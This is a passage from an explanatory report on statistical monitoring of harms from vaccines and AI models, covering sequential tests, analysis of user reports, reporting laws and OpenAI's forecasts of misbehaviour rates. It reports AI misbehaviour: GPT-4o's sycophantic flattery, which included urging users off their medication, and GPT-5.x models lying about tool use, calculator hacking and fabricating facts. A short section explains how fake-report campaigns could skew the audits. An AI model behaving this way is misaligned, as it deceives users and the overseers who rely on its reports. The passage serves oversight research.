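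*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) reported that 33 of the 1,009 doctors crossed a threshold with a 97% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. At the same proportions, between 320 and 880 of the country's 27,000 doctors would have come under suspicion. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts only for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

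### Weekly checks in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with several American health plans in 1990. It links the vaccinations of more than nine million members to their later diagnoses, so unlike VAERS, it covers vaccinated people who stayed well. Since 2005 its researchers have checked new vaccines almost in real time, using weekly counts of vaccinations and of a few chosen illnesses.

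They began with Wald's test. When they tested one new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, one test raised an alarm and the other indicated no increase. Davis explains that the result can depend on which increase the researchers test for. Suppose 100 cases are expected and 120 occur. This result is 6.5 times as probable under a 20% increase as under no increase, so it is evidence of harm in a test for a 20% increase. But a doubling would have produced about 200 cases, and 120 is about 20 million times as probable under no increase as under a doubling, so a test for a doubling would indicate no increase.

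The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which chooses the increase that best fits the data. If c cases occur and μ were expected, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a risk R times as high as normal is

c × ln R − (R − 1) × μ.

This is largest when R = c/μ. Substituting that value gives the test statistic

μ − c + c × ln(c/μ),

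which researchers set to zero if c is no greater than μ. For 120 cases against 100 expected, it is 1.88.

Because the statistic always uses the value of R that gives the strongest evidence of an increase, Wald's boundaries would produce too many false alarms. The researchers instead choose a false-alarm rate and a maximum length of surveillance, and calculate the alarm threshold numerically. In the running example, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a limit of 200,000 turns (20 expected failures), the threshold is about 3.63. After 80,000 turns, when 8 failures are expected, maxSPRT would raise an alarm at 17 failures, Wald's test at 16, and the fixed test at 14. MaxSPRT needs three more failures than the fixed test, but it lets the auditor check at any time without having to guess the size of the increase.

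A single failure in the first hundred or so turns would also push the test statistic above 3.63. One failure would be a poor reason to act, so vaccine researchers have sometimes required at least two or three cases before they count an alarm.

#### A true signal

Merck's MMRV vaccine, licensed in 2005, protects against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (varicella) in one injection. During routine weekly monitoring, the Datalink team saw more seizures than expected among vaccinated children, nearly all caused by fever. The team already knew that the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) could cause such seizures, so it compared the MMRV group with children who had received MMR and a separate chickenpox vaccine. The MMRV group had about twice the risk.

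The researchers alerted the US vaccine advisory committee in February 2008 and kept collecting data. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* re-examined the risk in twice as many vaccinated children. By the CDC's count, more than 83,000 of them received MMRV. Seven to 10 days after vaccination, the risk was 1.98 times as high with MMRV as with separate injections (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

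The larger study included the children whose seizures had caused the alarm, so it was not an independent test. But if the excess had been a fluke, the additional children would have pulled the ratio towards 1, and it stayed at about 2. The timing also suggests that the vaccine was the cause, since the seizures were concentrated in a few days instead of spread over the following weeks. The CDC now recommends separate injections for the first dose in children under four, unless the parents prefer the combined one.

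#### A false signal

While testing the system on old records, the team compared two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier trials had led them to expect fewer seizures with the newer, acellular version than with the whole-cell version it replaced, but the sequential analysis indicated more.

The researchers went back to each health plan's raw data and found that recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, most likely because the plans had improved their data collection. Children who received the newer vaccine were vaccinated later, when the plans missed fewer seizures. Suppose the older vaccine causes 20 seizures per 100,000 doses and the plans record 30% of them, while the newer one causes 10 and the plans record 90%. The plans will then record 6 seizures per 100,000 doses for the older vaccine and 9 for the newer one. Once the researchers controlled for the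 trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

The team could recognize this result as suspicious because trials had already compared the vaccines. There may be no such trials for a new AI model, so a company that improves its grader when it releases the model could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the Datalink's experience and concluded that some causes of false signals were preventable but that others would occur in any such system. They considered it essential to check whether cases cluster in time after vaccination, to control for other differences between groups, and to read the medical charts. *H1N1 and seasonal influenza vaccine safety in the vaccine safety datalink project* describes a similar procedure, which the Datalink used to monitor flu vaccines in 2009–10. More recently, *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in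 pregnancy* recommends doing a large, well-designed study after this kind of rapid analysis, because the early samples are too small to control for much.

The absence of an alarm can also be useful temporarily. In 2005 VAERS received a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. Monitoring through the Datalink, in place since the vaccine's introduction, showed no increase in the syndrome, which helped health officials decide to continue vaccinating. This was weak evidence of safety because so few people had been vaccinated, and Davis notes that a definitive answer required a much larger study.

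### Betting against the null hypothesis

Statisticians now treat Wald's test as one case of a more general method based on e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

The usual way to explain e-values is with a bettor who thinks the null hypothesis is false. In the running example, the bettor starts with $1 and stakes about a ten-thousandth of it on the next turn being a failure, at odds of 9,999 to 1, which are fair if the failure rate is still 10 per 100,000. If the turn is a failure, the bettor's wealth doubles, and otherwise it falls by 0.01%. The bettor then stakes the same fraction of the new total on the following turn, and so on. Each turn multiplies the bettor's wealth and Wald's likelihood ratio by the same factor, so the wealth in dollars always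 equals that ratio.

If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy can raise the bettor's expected wealth above $1. Suppose the bettor decides to quit on reaching $20. If the chance of ever getting there is P, the expected wealth at the end is at least 20 × P, which can't be more than 1. So P is at most 1/20. The general rule is Ville's inequality:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An auditor who raises an alarm only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they look or when they stop. The target is 20 instead of Wald's 16 because this test has no lower boundary, so it will eventually detect any real doubling. That makes β 0 and (1 − β)/α equal to 1/0.05, or 20. By Wald's equation, detecting a doubling this way takes about 77,500 turns on average instead of 49,300.

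A bettor who doesn't know how large the increase might be can split the money equally among, for example, bets on increases of 20%, 100% and 400%. Total wealth is still a valid e-value, and it will reach $20 if any one of the three bets grows to 60 times its stake. Splitting the money avoids the contradiction the Datalink researchers encountered, and the threshold needs no special calculation.

E-values from separate sets of data can also be multiplied, as long as each one is valid given the earlier results. If two auditors each get an e-value of 5 from fresh samples, their combined e-value is 25, which is enough for an alarm. Elffers mistakenly multiplied p-values in this way in Lucia de Berk's case. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that drug regulators multiply the e-values from a developer's successive trials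 and approve the drug once the combined e-value passes a set threshold. The chance of approving an ineffective drug would stay below a chosen limit, even if the developer decided after each trial whether to run another. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to audits of AI systems.

For a single fixed sample, an e-value is usually more conservative than a p-value. In the earlier example of 14 failures in 80,000 turns, the p-value was 3.4%, but the likelihood ratio was 5.5, well below the threshold of 20. Twenty failures would give a ratio of 352. The bettor must place each bet before seeing the outcome, so an audit can't count the viral screenshots that prompted it.

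### Wrong base rates and changing cases

All of these guarantees depend on the null hypothesis using the correct base rate. If the true base rate is 12 per 100,000 turns instead of 10, and the new model is no worse than the old one, the false-alarm rate of the Wald test above rises from 4% to 13%. If the base rate is 15, the false-alarm rate is about 40%. The problem is worse without a lower boundary. If the true rate exceeds about 14.4 per 100,000, the likelihood ratio tends to grow with more data, so the apparent evidence against the new model gets stronger and a false alarm is certain eventually.

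*Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives exact thresholds for a version of maxSPRT that allows for uncertainty in a base rate the auditor estimated from a limited sample. This version can't correct a base rate that comes from the wrong population or from a period when people recorded fewer cases. Researchers can look for such errors by running the same test on illnesses that the vaccine could not plausibly cause. If several of those also raise alarms, the base rates are probably wrong. An AI company could run the same check on kinds of failure that an update should not have affected.

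A changing mix of cases has the same effect as a wrong base rate. Risk adjustment helps only if the auditor knows which features of a request matter and how much. The Imperial team's adjustment for age, for example, did not account for care homes.

One way around both problems, which doesn't require knowing the base rate, is to run the old and new models on the same stream of requests and record which model produces each failure. If the models are equally reliable, each failure is equally likely to come from either. If the new model fails twice as often, each failure has a two-thirds chance of being its own. Each failure by the new model then multiplies the likelihood ratio by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each failure by the old one multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

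With Wald's boundaries of 16 and 0.21, this test would need about 34 failures on average to detect a doubling. In the running example, that is about 112,000 turns per model, compared with 185,000 for the fixed test that estimates the old rate from a sample. A change in the mix of requests would affect both models, but it could still mislead the auditor if the new model were worse only at the kind of request that had become more common.

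## Testing user reports about AI systems for groups that are harmed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to make impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, including some in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

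OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's own checks had not stopped the release. Its prepared evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and relied partly on the same kind of ratings in the trial, so flattery that users enjoyed could score well in both. A larger trial would therefore probably have produced the same wrong result with greater precision.

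Complaints worked in this case because the change reached almost everyone at once. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and they could show the flattery in funny or alarming screenshots. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many serious flaws would never spread this way. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises developed over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Those posts led to no comparable public action, although the problem was probably also harder to fix.

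A failure that affects few people can be hard to detect in the overall rate. Suppose the new model in the running example still fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns for most people, but in 50 of every 100,000 for a group that accounts for 2% of turns. The overall rate rises only to 10.8 per 100,000, and detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 10 million graded turns. An auditor who suspected that the model failed more often for this group could grade the group's turns separately, but perhaps nobody suspects it.

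### From shares of reports to relative risk

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a way to use user reports to find groups that an AI system harms. The method compares a group's share of the reports about a system with its share of the system's users. If Spanish speakers are a tenth of users but send a quarter of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. This method compares groups who use the same product, whereas the proportional reporting ratio for drugs compares one product with others. It also requires the number of users in each group, which drug regulators often lack.

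The null hypothesis is that the group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of users, where the tester chooses β. By Bayes' rule,

share of reports / share of users = P(report | group) / P(report).

The chance of a report equals the rate of harm times the number of reports per harm. The right-hand side is therefore the product of two ratios:

(group's reports per harm / average reports per harm) × (group's rate of harm / average rate of harm).

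The second ratio is the group's relative risk. If the first ratio is at most b and the product is at least β, the relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75, and no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. Members of the group are then harmed at least 40% more often than the average user.

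"Reports per harm" includes mistaken reports, which can make up a large share of the total when harm is rare. Suppose users report 1% of failures and also mistakenly report one in a million turns that had no failure. If there are 10 failures per 100,000 turns, half of all reports are mistaken. A small group with twice the average failure rate would then be over-represented in the reports by a factor of only 1.5. Mistaken reports therefore make a real disparity look smaller when they are spread evenly across groups, and they can create a false disparity when they are concentrated in one group.

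Dai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the group's actual rate of harm. If unharmed members report at f times the average rate for all users, and harmed members at t times that rate, the limit is

(β − f) / (t − f).

With β = 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, at least half the group must have been harmed. These values only make sense for common harms. In the running example, if nobody sends mistaken reports, a user who has just experienced a failure is 10,000 times as likely to report as the average user, so f = 0 and t = 10,000. The minimum share harmed then falls to 15 per 100,000.

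### A separate bet on each group

Reports arrive one at a time and could come from many groups, so the method runs a sequential test for each group. In one version, which uses e-values, a bettor for each group starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. If u is the group's share of users and λ is the stake, between 0 and 1, a report from the group multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ(1 − βu), and any other report multiplies it by 1 − λβu. The test adjusts the stake based on earlier reports.

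For a group with 10% of users and β = 2, a bet at the maximum stake multiplies wealth by 1.8 when a report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If it sends 40%, wealth tends to grow.

With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the overall false-alarm rate, the Bonferroni correction raises the target from $10 to $290. Because wealth grows by multiplication, this takes about 2.5 times as many reports, not 29 times as many. The group that sends 40% of reports would reach $290 after about 56 reports instead of 23. A group with 1% of users and the same fourfold over-representation would need about 715, so small groups wait much longer for an alarm. (These figures assume the maximum stake throughout. The actual test has to learn how much to stake and usually takes longer.)

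The group with 2% of turns and five times the failure rate would send about 9.3% of reports, and the same calculation gives an alarm after about 220 reports. If users report 1% of failures, those reports would require about 200 million turns. Nobody has to grade those turns, and a popular model may handle that many in a day or two.

Dai and colleagues also try two versions of a simpler test, which they call a sequential Z-test. It raises an alarm when the number of reports from a group exceeds βu times the total by a certain margin. After t reports, with g groups and a false-alarm rate of α, the margin is

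C × √(2.07t × ln(g(2 + log₂ t)² / α)).

The finite-sample version sets C to 1/2, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid at any sample size. The asymptotic version sets C to √(βu(1 − βu)), which is smaller, but its guarantee is only approximate until there are many reports. For a group with βu = 2%, the finite-sample version needs roughly 13 times as many reports as the asymptotic version.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccines

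To see how early the tests could have found a known problem, Dai and colleagues ran them on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They defined 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from government data. The table gives the number of reports before each test flagged men aged 18 to 29, and the date in 2021 when the last of those reports arrived.

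| β | Asymptotic Z-test | Betting test | Finite-sample Z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 (February 22) | 61 (March 23) | 69 (March 28) |
| 2.5 | 49 (March 10) | 69 (March 28) | 74 (March 31) |
| 3 | 70 (March 30) | 80 (April 5) | 111 (April 20) |

All three tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 first. At β = 2, the betting test flagged them on May 8, after 241 reports. Studies identifying young men as the most affected group were published later.

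The asymptotic test was the fastest, but Dai and colleagues had to keep it from stopping before 25 reports because its guarantee is unreliable in small samples. Leaving out the Bonferroni correction made every test stop sooner, but the difference was fairly minor, probably in part because the betting test has to find a suitable stake whether its target is $10 or $290.

The real order of the reports seems to have helped the tests raise an alarm early. In that order, both tests needed fewer than 70 reports. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles, and the finite-sample test in only about 20. Perhaps young men made up a larger share of the early reports than of the later ones, since boys became eligible for vaccination later. If so, the reports violated the tests' assumption that all reports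 come from one fixed distribution.

The comparison also can't show that the vaccine caused the illness. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they would be over-represented among people who fell ill by coincidence after vaccination. Vaccine researchers usually compare cases with the rate expected in the same age group. An AI auditor needs a similar check because some groups may ask riskier questions.

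An alarm in March would also have required someone to be watching for myocarditis already. An agency that watched 1,000 conditions in 29 groups would have to raise the target from $290 to $290,000. At the same rate of growth, reaching the higher target takes a little over twice as many reports, which is reasonable because the agency wouldn't have to guess the condition.

### Mortgage applicants who were refused

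In the second experiment, Dai and colleagues could check whether the flagged groups had been harmed. They used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The news site The Markup had earlier found racial disparities in the same national data.

Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first simulation, refused applicants with healthy finances reported 90% of the time and those with the worst finances 10%. In the second, everyone who was refused reported. The third swapped the two rates from the first. The table gives the number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, averaged over 100 random orders, with the flagged group's average true relative risk in parentheses.

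| β | Healthy applicants report most | Everyone refused reports | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Misleading reports triggered the alarm earlier, but the groups it identified were harmed somewhat less. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26, because the test slows down as β approaches the group's actual over-representation. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and retesting the same data with higher values. These tests remain valid when the data are reused this way.

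The Z-tests did worse. The asymptotic version stopped after 271 reports on average when healthy applicants reported least and β = 1.6, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The finite-sample version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 runs when healthy applicants reported most and β = 1.8.

The betting test also did much better than its guarantee. When healthy applicants reported least, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. With b = 2.7, an alarm at β = 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.67, which is compatible with the group being safer than average. Guaranteeing 1.2 would require β = 3.24. The flagged groups' true relative risk averaged 1.76, but a tester without the full data could not have known that. In all three simulations, reporting depended only on an applicant's finances, so none tested what happens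 if one group complains more than another in the same financial position.

### What the auditor has to know

Most AI companies don't know the age or ethnicity of all their users, so they can misjudge a group's share of users. If a company thinks a group is 5% of users when it is 10%, the group's over-representation in reports will look twice as large as it is. Teenagers who are 5% of users but account for 15% of turns will be over-represented threefold even if the company counts users correctly and every turn is equally safe for everyone. The share of turns is therefore a better benchmark for AI models than the share of users.

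The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to find manufacturing faults. An AI company could compare model versions, languages or connected tools, using its logs to calculate each one's share of turns.

Differences in reporting are harder to measure, because they can't be estimated from the reports alone. A company could estimate them from a failure that its logs record even when users don't report it, such as a crash. If a group has 10% of the crashes but sends 15% of the crash reports, it sends 1.5 times the average number of reports per crash. But people who readily report a crash may be too embarrassed to report that a chatbot encouraged a delusion.

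Grading a random sample of the flagged group's turns avoids the problem. In the running example, where the group has five times the failure rate, detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 11,000 of the group's turns, compared with about 10 million turns from users in general. So even reports too biased to establish a relative risk can greatly reduce the amount of grading by identifying which group to sample.

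The auditor also has to choose the category of harm before counting. An auditor who notices several complaints from Spanish speakers about wrong medicine doses should test for that pattern only in later complaints, because the earlier ones suggested the hypothesis. Statisticians left the Juliana hospital data out of their retest in Lucia de Berk's case for the same reason.

### What a coordinated campaign could do

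The tests assume that reports are independent, but one user can send several. For a group with 10% of users and β = 2, ten reports in a row from one member at the maximum stake multiply the bettor's wealth by 1.8^10, or about 357, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Accepting only one report per account would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent a campaign by many people.

Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and sends 10 of 100 genuine reports. A campaign then adds 34 fake reports in the group's name, which raises its share to 44 of 134, or 33%. At the maximum stake, the bettor's wealth would be 1.8^44 × 0.8^90, or about $324, and the test would raise an alarm about a group that has suffered no extra harm.

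A campaign of fake reports can also hide harm. If a group with 10% of users sends 30 of 100 reports, it is over-represented threefold. Fifty fake reports from other users would lower its share to 30 of 150, or 20%, which no longer exceeds the limit at β = 2.

Matching each report to a logged conversation would expose most made-up reports, but it would not help if an organization urged its members to report real failures that other users ignore. If its members sent three times as many reports per failure as everyone else, they could be over-represented among the reports almost threefold without being at greater risk. The auditor could look for a sudden burst of reports and rerun the test without it, but the surest check is again a random sample of turns.

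### Aggregated individual reporting

In a paper that first appeared in 2025, Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a permanent system for such reports. People affected by a particular AI system describe their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. In the June 2026 version, Dai and colleagues write that they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

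Existing incident databases can't show whether one model fails a particular group, because their entries concern many different systems and seldom describe ordinary interactions. The AI Incident Database, for instance, mostly collects news stories about any AI system, such as one about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. Counting these stories can give a rough idea of which kinds of incident attract coverage.

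Collecting individual complaints isn't enough if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank involved, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. VAERS, by contrast, is designed to find patterns, such as the one that led to the warning about RotaShield.

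The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organization. A developer can check reports against its logs and fix the model, but it can withhold the results. An outside organization can publish the results, but its funding may run out and it may not be able to force a change. In one Mozilla study, volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were the worst affected. YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response.

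Dai and colleagues concede that biased reports, organized attacks and low participation could make such a system fail. They argue that only building one will show how serious these problems are.

### Legal duties to report incidents and trends

An AI developer that found a pattern of harm to a particular group in its user reports would usually have no specific duty to report it. The main AI laws on incident reporting require reports of single serious events, while the EU's law on medical devices also requires reports of trends.

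| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent categories | August 2, 2026, but with little effect yet |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 1, 2027 |
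| EU medical device regulation, Article 88 | A statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects | None in the article | May 26, 2021 |

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious harm to health, once they establish a causal link to their system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Many such harms also happen without AI, so the best evidence of a link may be an excess over the base rate, but the article doesn't require anyone to calculate that excess. "Widespread infringement", which covers unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states, comes closest to describing a pattern of harm, but it has no statistical test either.

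The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a later amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections, but the duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because they include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

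The American thresholds are much higher. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, a critical safety incident is any of the following: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An increase from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 turns would not qualify as a critical safety incident, however many users it affected, unless at least one of the failures met the definition.

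The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act's final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states will let the public report incidents, and each will publish combined figures every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Those figures will cover only critical safety incidents, and neither law requires them to include the number of turns, so nobody could calculate a rate from them.

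Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) is closer to what a statistician would want. A manufacturer of medical devices must report a significant increase in the frequency of incidents, compared with the frequency foreseen in the device's documentation, if the increase could affect the balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must also specify its statistical method and observation period in its monitoring plan, which makes it harder to change the test after seeing the data.

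This rule is weak because the manufacturer chooses the test and the article sets no minimum power. In the running example, an AI developer with the same freedom could choose a 1% significance level and an observation period of 20,000 turns. It would then report an increase only if it saw at least seven failures, and a model whose failure rate had doubled would produce that many just 11% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by requiring 80% power to detect a doubling, which would take about 124,000 turns at the same significance level.

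## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior rates before release

Under Article 88 of the EU's medical device regulation, a manufacturer compares the number of incidents with the frequency it had predicted. None of the AI laws on incident reporting requires such a prediction, but OpenAI has published forecasts of misbehavior rates since March 2026. Williams and colleagues, who measured the doubling of hateful content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, also tested how well OpenAI could have forecast it using a method they call Deployment Simulation.

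### How the simulation works

1. Researchers take a random sample of turns from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the user's latest message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader labels each reply for every kind of misbehavior on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
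5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

In the running example, OpenAI might start from 200,000 turns with the old model. The old model's replies would contain about 20 failures and the new model's about 40, so OpenAI would forecast 20 failures per 100,000 turns. No user would have seen the new model's 40 bad replies.

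The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so misbehavior rates could differ in those chats.

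The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 categories of misbehavior before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Predicting the direction of change

A company deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know which kinds of misbehavior will become more common. OpenAI's older tests use what Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts, which are difficult conversations that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine categories of disallowed content, so three new models give 27 changes in misbehavior rates on which to compare the two methods.

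| Size of the actual change | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation did much better on the large changes and no better on the small ones. Many of the small changes, such as a fall in self-harm content from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 turns, are probably noise, and nobody could be expected to predict their direction. But a company reading a forecast before release doesn't know whether the actual change will be large.

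The 12 to 7 result for large changes is also less impressive than it looks. Three of the older tests' six errors concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model. The tests therefore predicted neither an increase nor a decrease, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

With extremism included, the two methods gave different answers for five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good, the simulation would be right all five times by chance 1 time in 32. Without extremism, the methods differed only twice, and the chance of the simulation being right both times is 1 in 4. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, the one model whose outcomes the researchers had not seen.

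### No overall gain over the previous rate

Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, half the forecasts would fall between about 6.7 and 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

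The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed one, the loss per turn is

−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000. A forecast of 10 then has a higher loss than a forecast of 20, by 0.0000386 per turn. This is also the average growth per turn of the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio, since both measure how much better one rate fits the data than the other.

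The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favor either one, so the researchers tested the average by recalculating it for every combination of signs, about a million in all. In 66% of the combinations, the average favored the simulation at least as much as it did in the real data, so p = 0.66.

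The result is inconclusive, and the test had little power. The loss grows with how common the misbehavior is, so misjudging a doubling from 100 to 200 per 100,000 adds ten times as much loss as misjudging one from 10 to 20. Three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) account for about four-fifths of the total difference between the methods. With differences of these sizes, the simulation could have reached p < 0.05 only by having a lower loss in all three and a slightly lower total loss across the other 17, but it had a lower loss in just one of the three.

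| Misbehavior, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, since it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. Williams and colleagues also note that the simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But that comparison favors the simulation, because choosing categories this way guarantees that the previous rate is off by at least 1.5-fold in each one.

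### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. At that rate, a billion turns would include 352,000 cases, compared with the 17,000 forecast.

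To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. This splits the error in two:

forecast / actual rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changes in what users ask, and the second measures how far the simulation differs from the real product. The two effects can partly cancel. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the second. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed.

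A developer can look for this fault before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations, where its actual rate of misbehavior is known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behavior. Several of the errors for deception and similar behavior were too large to be explained by chance.

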